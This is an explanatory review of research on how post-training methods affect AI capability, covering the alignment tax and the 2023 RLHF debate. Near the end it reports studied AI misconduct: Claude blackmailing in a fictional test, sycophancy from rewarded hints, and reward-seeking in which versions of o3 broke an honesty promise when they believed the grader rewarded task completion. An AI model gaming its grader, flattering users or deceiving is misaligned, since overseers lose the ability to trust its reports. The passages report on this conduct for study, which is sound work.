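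After reward training, the base model did better than the fixed rule. During the first 100 steps it mostly learned to leave out filler. After that, it searched more often and its reward rose quickly. The smaller base model, with three billion weights, gained much less, reaching 30.3% against 27.0% for the single search. Jin and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so their results don't show how often the untrained base model would have found the answers in hundreds of attempts.

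### Form first, then skill

Cheng and colleagues showed in more detail how a model that ignores a tool learns to use it. They fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that writes short pieces of code and builds on their results. They chose problems that this teacher solved much more often with Python than without it. Fine-tuning on their best selection of data raised the smaller model's accuracy with Python on HMMT 2025, another maths competition, from 58.3% to 82.5%.

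In the larger model, accuracy fell early in SFT while the number of Python calls rose sharply. The model had learned to call Python, but it repeated checks, got stuck in loops and ran out of space. Later, the results of its calls began to help it reach the answer, and accuracy improved. With still more SFT, accuracy levelled off or declined as the model copied irrelevant habits of its teacher, such as the length of the teacher's answers.

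Reward training worked when the researchers began it after eight passes through the SFT data, but collapsed when they began after one or 16. After only one pass, the rewards reinforced bad habits. The researchers rewarded only correct answers, not the use of Python, on problems hard enough to make Python useful. The finished models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025. The teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 99.2% with the same tool, so much of the new skill may have come from it.

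### Do dependent lookups bring out something new?

The studies so far leave open whether reward training lets a model solve new tasks when it has the same tool before and after training. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They argue that pass@k is too blunt for agents because it ignores how many steps each attempt may take. Their measure, PASS@(*k*, *T*), is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use the tool up to *T* times. It is estimated in the same way as pass@k, and equals ordinary pass@k when *T* = 0. Varying *k* and *T* separately distinguishes the effect of more attempts from the effect of more steps.

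The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. Its only tool was a search over ten paragraphs supplied with each question, two of which were relevant. Half of the 200 training questions asked for a comparison, which takes two separate lookups. The other half needed dependent lookups, as in the example of the film director. One copy was trained with SFT on an example solution to each question. Another was trained with GRPO on the same questions and received a reward only for the right answer.

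Zhai and colleagues then tested each version on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 maths problems without the tool. They counted a question as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded, with up to five searches per attempt. The figures in brackets are the numbers of questions gained and lost relative to the starting model.

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After reward training |
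|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 (+5, −0) | 84 (+3, −3) |
| Comparisons | 82 | 85 (+5, −2) | 86 (+5, −1) |
| Dependent lookups | 77 | 73 (+3, −7) | 81 (+5, −1) |

On questions that required dependent lookups, the model could answer five new ones after reward training and could no longer answer one. After supervised fine-tuning, it gained three and lost seven. The reward-trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in maths. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expands what an agent can do when a task requires a chain of lookups.

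The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. An exact sign test uses only the questions on which two models differ. If training made no difference, each of those questions would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Six questions would then split five to one, or more unevenly, 22% of the time. For the seven losses and three gains from SFT, the figure is 34%. Neither version is therefore reliably different from the starting model.

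Of the ten questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the reward-trained model solved nine and the SFT model solved one. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reward training worked better than this form of SFT, but it comes from a single training run of each kind and is one of several comparisons.

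As a different check, Zhai and colleagues simulated repeated sampling and found 95% intervals of two to eight questions gained and one to five lost. They take intervals above zero as a sign that the result is not noise. But two batches of attempts from the same model would also usually differ on a few questions, and the intervals for gains and losses overlap. A version of the reward-trained model saved 150 steps before training ended solved 78 of the questions, only one more than the starting model.

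The results also give little support to the idea that the gain comes from chaining searches. With one search per attempt, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 dependent questions in 64 attempts, and the reward-trained model solved 71. A second search raised both scores by nine, to 76 and 80, so the gap stayed at four questions. The high scores with one search also show that a small collection of paragraphs, guessing and the model's own knowledge can often make up for the missing second search. One search would probably be less effective on the open web.

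Even if the five gains are real, they may not be new capabilities. Zhai and colleagues define a new capability as a solution that the starting model could not reach with unlimited attempts, but they tested only 64, and a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of failing all 64. The gains count as creation at 64 attempts, but if the starting model could reach the same solutions with more, training would have elicited abilities it already had.

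Their own explanation supports this. They found that reward training made the model favour those of its existing search strategies that more often led to a right answer, without adding many new ones. The starting model could predict the reward-trained model's search queries fairly well, but its reasoning about the results less well. In all five questions gained through training, the starting model had found the first fact but failed to use it properly in the next search. The trained model more often copied the name it needed straight from the first result.

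Unlike reward training, SFT made the model's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the reward-trained model about 46 and the SFT model about 15. The SFT model probably lost some of its rare successes as a result. Both methods used the same questions, but the comparison is still uneven because SFT used one solution per question, written from a fixed template, while the reward-trained model learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts. The experiment did not test SFT on the successful attempts, which is the comparison Li and Liu recommend.

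With only one attempt, the reward-trained model was no more reliable than the starting model on dependent lookups, answering 33.5% correctly compared with 36.3%. On comparisons, it scored 27.8% when each attempt allowed five searches, up from the starting model's 18.6%. But the starting model had scored 31.6% with a limit of two searches, so allowing more searches had made it worse. The reward-trained model scored 29.9% with two searches and nearly as well with five. On these questions, it seems to have learned mainly to keep extra searches from lowering its accuracy.

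## Does alignment tuning cost capability or add it?

Most of the gains described so far came from training models to do tasks well. Developers also train models to be honest, to accept correction and to refuse dangerous requests, which might make them worse at other things. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model aligned, and it is negative if alignment training improves performance.

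Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that made InstructGPT, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. All three discourage companies from using alignment methods, because a company in a competitive market can't let itself fall far behind.

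### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on several standard language tests. The table gives results for the largest models when the prompt included worked examples.

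| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | SFT and RLHF | SFT and RLHF, with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows their remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict samples of its pretraining text during RLHF. This recovered most of the lost performance, and contractors liked the answers just as much. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. In a small version of the model, a penalty 100 times the usual strength still left some of the losses and greatly lowered the reward.

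Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning reduced the performance loss but doubled the training time. Training the final model still took only about 1.6% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3, not counting the contractors' work.

Some of the loss may have come from answer format. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the final model 15.2, so the remedy hardly helped. With examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. DROP's scoring measures how closely the model's words match a short expected answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. The examples show the model how short its answers should be.

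### The choice of baseline

In translation, the final InstructGPT model scored three points below GPT-3 but nearly two points above the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Whether alignment tuning appears to reduce or improve translation ability therefore depends on which of these models is the baseline.

Comparing a tuned model with its base model measures everything that tuning did, including teaching the model to treat a prompt as a request. METR made this comparison in its GPT-4 experiment. Comparing the tuned model with the supervised model isolates the effect of the later preference or reward training. To measure how much capability is lost to refusal training alone, a developer needs a helpful-only model, which has had the same training to follow instructions and perform well but no training to refuse.

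*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for the safety training of reasoning models, gives a formal definition:

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀)

*J* is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training, θ is the model after it, and Δ is the change in *J* between them. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax. Otherwise the tax is zero, so it can't be negative. *SAVeR²* calls θ₀ the "base" model, although it has already been through reasoning training. A study that uses this baseline can find a large tax even if the finished model is far better than the pretrained model.

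### Small models, large models and forgetting

Early work at Anthropic suggested that alignment tuning takes little capability away from large models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions, such as a prompt asking for helpful and honest behaviour, did not reduce the performance of large models. The company then tested full RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Smaller models got much worse on a wide range of tests after this training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and as well as before when it included some.

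That pattern suggests that tuning elicited an ability the base model already had, since a few examples in the prompt were enough for the untuned model to match the tuned one. The same training also made models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code better at programming, and the researchers presumed this was because the models followed instructions better.

Size can't be the only factor, because InstructGPT had 175 billion weights and still lost capability until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning. The two companies also used different data and tests.

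*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during training. The researchers first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with three billion weights, on conversations. They then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These changes are relative to the conversation-tuned model, so they exclude any gains or losses from the first round of tuning.

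They treated the tax as forgetting and compared ways to prevent it. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and restricting which changes training could make all preserved more of the old abilities, but they also lowered the reward. The best method was one of the simplest. It averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them. Averaging the two models gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than the usual drift penalty. It also beat replaying pretraining text, OpenAI's remedy, on two of three groups of tests. The replayed text was about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have given the model too little practice in some abilities.

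### Safety training on reasoning models

Reasoning models revived the question because developers now risked losing a new skill that was expensive to train. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen 32B Instruct to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of responses contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the other, from a dataset called SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each question. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

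| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. Training it on short refusals nearly eliminated those answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain instead removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by only seven points. SafeChain took 15 minutes of training rather than 10, a slightly higher development tax.

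Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the safety data contained only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to maintain other skills. The short examples also repeated the same brief reasoning 1,000 times, so the model may have learned to stop reasoning early on every question, including the maths problems. If so, the loss in reasoning ability came from how the examples taught refusal, and a model could learn to refuse without that loss.

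Results on two other reasoning models show how much the data matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage. Harmful answers also fell only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

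Later studies support the suspicion about unfamiliar text. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or by other models give a poor trade-off, and proposes rewriting them to resemble the model's own writing. It also cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples improved the trade-off, so Huang and colleagues' result for short refusals is not a general rule about length.

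Changing the training method may also help. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety training weakened reasoning and gave unstable safety gains, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning in several model families. The method relies on reward models, so any gaps in the unsafe content they detect carry over to the trained model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such trade-offs, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

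### Forgetting under demonstrations and under rewards

A comparison that involved no safety training suggests that part of the alignment tax comes from the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems with either SFT or reward training. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, with or without long reasoning. For reward training, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. They then tested the models on maths, contest programming, and general language tasks such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions.

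| Training | Maths | Programming | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.3% | 23.5% | 29.0% |
| Rewards | 53.8% | 40.6% | 53.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on long solutions brought most of the gain in maths but cut the score on general language tasks by more than half. Reward training improved both. More than 20 published reasoning models showed the same tendency, although they also differed in size and data.

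The losses from SFT are probably smaller than they appear in the table. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement contains invented information, the model with long reasoning scored 2.3%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the model was probably not giving its answers in the expected form. The base model also scored below chance, at 35.7%. As with DROP, the score depends on format as well as ability, though a user who needs a usable answer would still notice the difference.

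Huan and colleagues found that reward training changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did, even on tasks unrelated to maths. Reward training uses the model's own attempts, while SFT pulls it towards text that another model wrote. This fits the finding that safety examples do less harm when they resemble the model's own writing. But reward training can also make a model lose rare solutions, and these scores would not show that loss because they measure single attempts.

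### Alignment training in 2026

The most direct recent evidence on capability comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution and openness to correction, and rewarded the model for showing them. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computing, but was trained on the ordinary mixture alone.

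The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 points. It was also at least as good on every reported capability test.

| Test | Baseline | With trait training | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | −1.1 to +10.7 |
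| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | −3.5 to +5.9 |

This is good evidence that this kind of training does not greatly reduce capability, and the researchers claim only that they found no loss. It is weaker evidence that the training adds capability. It is not obvious why training on conversations about honesty and caution should make a model seven points better at software engineering, and with one model of each kind, chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gain.

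One drawback was that the trait-trained model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where many of the refusals may have been appropriate. Among answers in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not explain the improvement in alignment.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main publication on alignment training from spring 2026, reports no scores for maths, coding or other general abilities, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced or improved them. Anthropic trained Claude models on documents about its written principles for Claude, stories about AI systems behaving well, and conversations in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas. The documents and stories together cut the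 rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%.

Training on three million tokens of advice reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. Good alignment data can evidently take much less compute to train on, although Claude had to write, review and rewrite each example first.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's training data before post-training, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude found fixes for all ten that did not lower the capabilities that Anthropic measured. But the rules excluded any method that lowered them, so the result shows that a search can find alignment methods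 with little or no loss of capability, not that alignment methods usually work this way. Anthropic also warns that it checked only a limited set of abilities.

In one part of that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. If such results hold up outside the tests, the development and time-to-deployment taxes could fall sharply. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

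### Can the tax be negative?

In 2024 some people working on alignment argued that the field should stop treating zero alignment tax, meaning no loss of capability from alignment, as the best possible outcome. Their main example was RLHF, which made models less toxic and also better at tasks and conversation. The leading companies adopted it because their products needed it. If other alignment methods also improved performance, companies would use them out of self-interest, because skipping them would make their products worse. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had warned that an alignment tax gives people a reason to prefer models that are more capable but unaligned.

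Critics replied that the people who judge answers in RLHF usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as useful, and more useful still to users who dislike refusals. On this view, the improvement comes from training for helpfulness, while training for harmlessness may still reduce capability. Anthropic's 2022 experiments support part of this reply. Anthropic found a measurable tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, though its larger reward models handled both better.

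OpenAI's trait experiment rewarded honesty and caution as well as usefulness, and capability scores did not fall. The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and it did not significantly improve on the alignment tests. They do not report that model's capability scores, which would have shown whether rewarding the traits affected capability differently from rewarding helpfulness.

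Training a model to refuse requests can have three effects, and only the last two count as an alignment tax. The model may decline to explain how to make a weapon, which is what the developer intended. It may decline harmless requests, which makes it less useful, although it may be as capable as before. It may also get worse at maths, an ability nobody meant to reduce.

Two further objections apply even if alignment work makes today's models more useful on average (a negative tax). First, a company that could improve its model more cheaply in another way still gives something up by spending the money on alignment. Second, a safe version of a much more powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. Whether useful alignment methods also speed up AI development is a separate question.

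### One line for each objective

If a developer reports a single figure for the alignment tax, a gain from one kind of training can hide a loss from another. It is better to report each objective separately, with its training method and baseline. The figures above cover several objectives, with changes in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Training | Compared with | Result on the objective | Effect on other abilities |
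|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | SFT, then RLHF with pretraining text | GPT-3 | Contractors preferred it in 85% of comparisons | SQuADv2 +0.2, DROP −1.9, translation −3.2 (test points) |
| Correct maths | Rewards | Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths +26.1 | Programming +10.9, general language tasks +7.5 |
| Correct maths | SFT on long solutions | Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths +22.1 | Programming −7.8, general language tasks −24.6 |
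| Refusing harmful requests | SFT on short refusals | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers −59.6 | Reasoning −30.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | SFT on SafeChain | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers −29.6 | Reasoning −7.1 |
| Honesty, fairness and caution | Rewards | Same training without the trait conversations | Alignment tests +9.1 | GPQA +4.7, SWE-Bench Pro +7.1, everyday refusals +1.2 |
| Avoiding blackmail | Documents and stories | Same model without them | Blackmail −46 | Not reported |

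The largest losses are all in the three rows that used SFT on text from another source, and two of those are the only rows about refusal. The table therefore can't show whether restraint itself reduces capability or whether the training method does. *Beyond SFT* suggests it is the training method, since it reports that reward-based safety training improved reasoning.

The lines also can't be added up, because they come from different models with different baselines. Within one model, though, they can show changes that a total would hide. Reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen 32B Instruct by 22.6 points, and SafeChain then lowered it by 7.1, for a net gain of 15.5. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would miss this loss. The last version also gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time, up from 16.7% in the first, because the safety training reversed only part of the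 increase caused by the reasoning training.

For leading commercial models, the most useful missing measurement is how much harmlessness training reduces their usefulness. A company could measure this by running the same capability tests on a released model and on a helpful-only version with otherwise identical training, and by counting how often each one refuses harmless requests.

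## Can alignment tuning be treated as neutral for capabilities?

People who call alignment tuning neutral for capabilities can mean that it leaves a model's abilities unchanged, that nobody could use the technique to make models more capable, or that publishing the research does not speed up the field. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a technique might leave every test score unchanged but still speed up the field by turning a model nobody would pay for into a product that attracts investors.

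Alignment tuning is not neutral for capabilities as a general rule, although a particular training step can be. GPT-4's exam average barely changed after tuning, but its success rate on METR's agent tasks rose about sixfold. A developer who had run only the exams would have concluded that the tuning was neutral. In contrast, training s1.1-32B on short refusals cut its reasoning score by about half.

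The main alignment techniques are not inherently neutral for capabilities. Pang and colleagues used a form of DPO to make a model much better at maths, choosing the preferred answers for their correctness. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the methods that give a chatbot its character can instil any trait, good or bad, and companies are more likely to use them to hold users' interest than for safety. Whether a training step is neutral therefore depends on what the developer rewards and which data they use.

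Whether alignment research speeds up the field is much harder to settle, because it depends on what other people would have done without it.

### The 2023 argument over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, he defended that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good by hastening dangerous AI. He made three main arguments about the work's effect on capabilities.

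1. RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities that bear directly on risk. It also mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well.
2. Other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so their side effects on progress were probably small.
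3. Avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of ability that nobody had noticed. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt when people realised what their models could do.

Christiano thought the benefits were large because researchers needed a basic method working before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved. He thought each RLHF project needs its own argument that it addresses a real failure, and did not claim that all work on RLHF counts as alignment.

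Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had been hard to sell because they said embarrassing things, and RLHF gave companies finer control over what chatbots said. He argued that RLHF, by removing this obstacle, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion into AI.

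Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, and that the public could talk to it directly and try it easily. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was tuned on answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned with RLHF.

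Their disagreement narrowed when they put numbers on it. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending did, and he worried that a race between two very large companies would make regulation harder. Both men were guessing at the effect of ChatGPT, to which RLHF was only one contributor.

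If a rival would have built RLHF a year later anyway, the early work did less harm, but also less good. Christiano accepted that the timing was what mattered and thought the early start was worthwhile. Someone who thinks safety research gains little from a head start, or that every week of delay is valuable, could accept all his facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

### What later events tested

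Within months, LIMA provided a partial test of one of the disputed points. Without any preference training, the model did well against DaVinci003, the RLHF-trained model that Christiano and Habryka had been arguing about. This gives some support to Christiano's view that good demonstrations can produce answers people like.

It is less relevant to Habryka's point, which was about what happens when millions of people try to provoke a chatbot. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was openly hostile to some users in February 2023. He said the product had suffered from the lack of RLHF. But he was relying on guesses about how Microsoft had trained it, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly.

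ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, which surprised even Habryka. This confirms that a convenient chatbot had great commercial value, but it doesn't show how much of the demand came from RLHF rather than the free interface or the stronger model.

The claim that RLHF adds little to risk-relevant abilities has held up better than the progress since 2023 might suggest. Reward training did become a main route to stronger reasoning, but the clearest example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used RLVR, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks and doesn't use human preferences. The evidence that human preferences alone improve reasoning remains weak. METR's agent results are harder to reconcile with Christiano's claim, since an agent that can carry out long tasks is more dangerous than one that cannot, though RLHF was only part of the post-training behind those results.

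Habryka's side could answer that RLVR grew out of RLHF. The two methods share a basic training loop, and OpenAI's early RLHF project required its engineers to build software for training large language models. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning is much older than either method, and scoring a maths answer with a program is an obvious idea. No one has measured how much sooner RLVR arrived because of RLHF.

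METR's comparison shows that a capability overhang can exist, since the base model's score gave little sign of what the tuned model could do. We can't observe whether avoiding RLHF would have led to a sudden jump later, because developers did not avoid it.

### Capability externalities

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, proposed a stricter standard for safety research. They use the term "capability externalities" for gains in general ability that safety work produces as a side effect, and they want researchers to keep these small. They judge a project by whether it improves safety more than ordinary progress in AI would have.

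Suppose that among existing models, every ten extra points on a general test come with eight extra points on a test of truthfulness. A technique that raises both scores by those amounts improves truthfulness no more than a larger model would. Hendrycks and Mazeika would regard the technique as real safety progress if it added the eight points of truthfulness without changing the general score.

RLHF does badly by this standard if Habryka is right about its commercial effects. Christiano's defence suggests an objection to the standard itself, since a method with large side effects may still be a necessary step towards one with small side effects. Applying the standard also requires distinguishing safety from general ability, and the original proposal offered little data for that.

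### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, investigated in three steps whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including GSM8K and MATH, and put every test on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score.
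3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. It compares two rankings of the same models, and runs from 100% if the order is the same to −100% if it is reversed.

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated a correlation below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

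| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
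| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including the two that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

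Their example of calibration shows how the choice of measure can produce the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models when measured by calibration error alone.

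A correlation across models cannot show what a training step does to one model. The 26 models differed in size, data and developer, and bigger models tended to do better on many things. MT-Bench could therefore track capability closely across models even if a particular round of preference training raised the MT-Bench score and changed nothing else. To test a training step, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the option of holding the model constant, but doubt that developers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular.

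The correlation also doesn't show whether the property matters. A more capable model may be more truthful, which benefits its users. The researchers reply that safety specialists should then work on something else, because larger models will bring the improvement anyway. That is advice about where to spend effort, and it relies on the trend continuing. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of nothing in particular would have one too.

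The boundary between high and low correlations is also uncertain. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 70%. Models from the same family are not independent, so the actual range is probably wider. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the differences between the two ends of the table, but it matters for benchmarks in the middle.

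### What reward training can teach besides the task

Neutrality can fail in the other direction too, when training for ability changes how a model behaves towards people. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this can happen to a trait that nobody rewarded. Let *s* be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies the answer's probability. The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to one. The change in how common the trait is then comes to:

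average of ω*s* − average of *s* = Cov(ω, *s*)

The right-hand side is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population.

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and that half of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones flatter the user. Flattery appears in 32% of all answers. If training raises the share of right answers to 70% and changes nothing else, flattery rises to 41%, even though the reward did not depend on flattery.

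In one experiment, researchers trained a very small instruction-tuned model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question included a hint from the user. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Because each question had four options, following such hints was a good strategy for a model that was poor at arithmetic. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would have gained less from following them.

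A more worrying by-product is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) will score highly and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, reason that the grader would probably detect the cheating, and write honest code instead. This model is reward-seeking but hasn't hacked anything, and it looks well behaved from the outside.

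To detect this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. The researchers used fine-tuning because the model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

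Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

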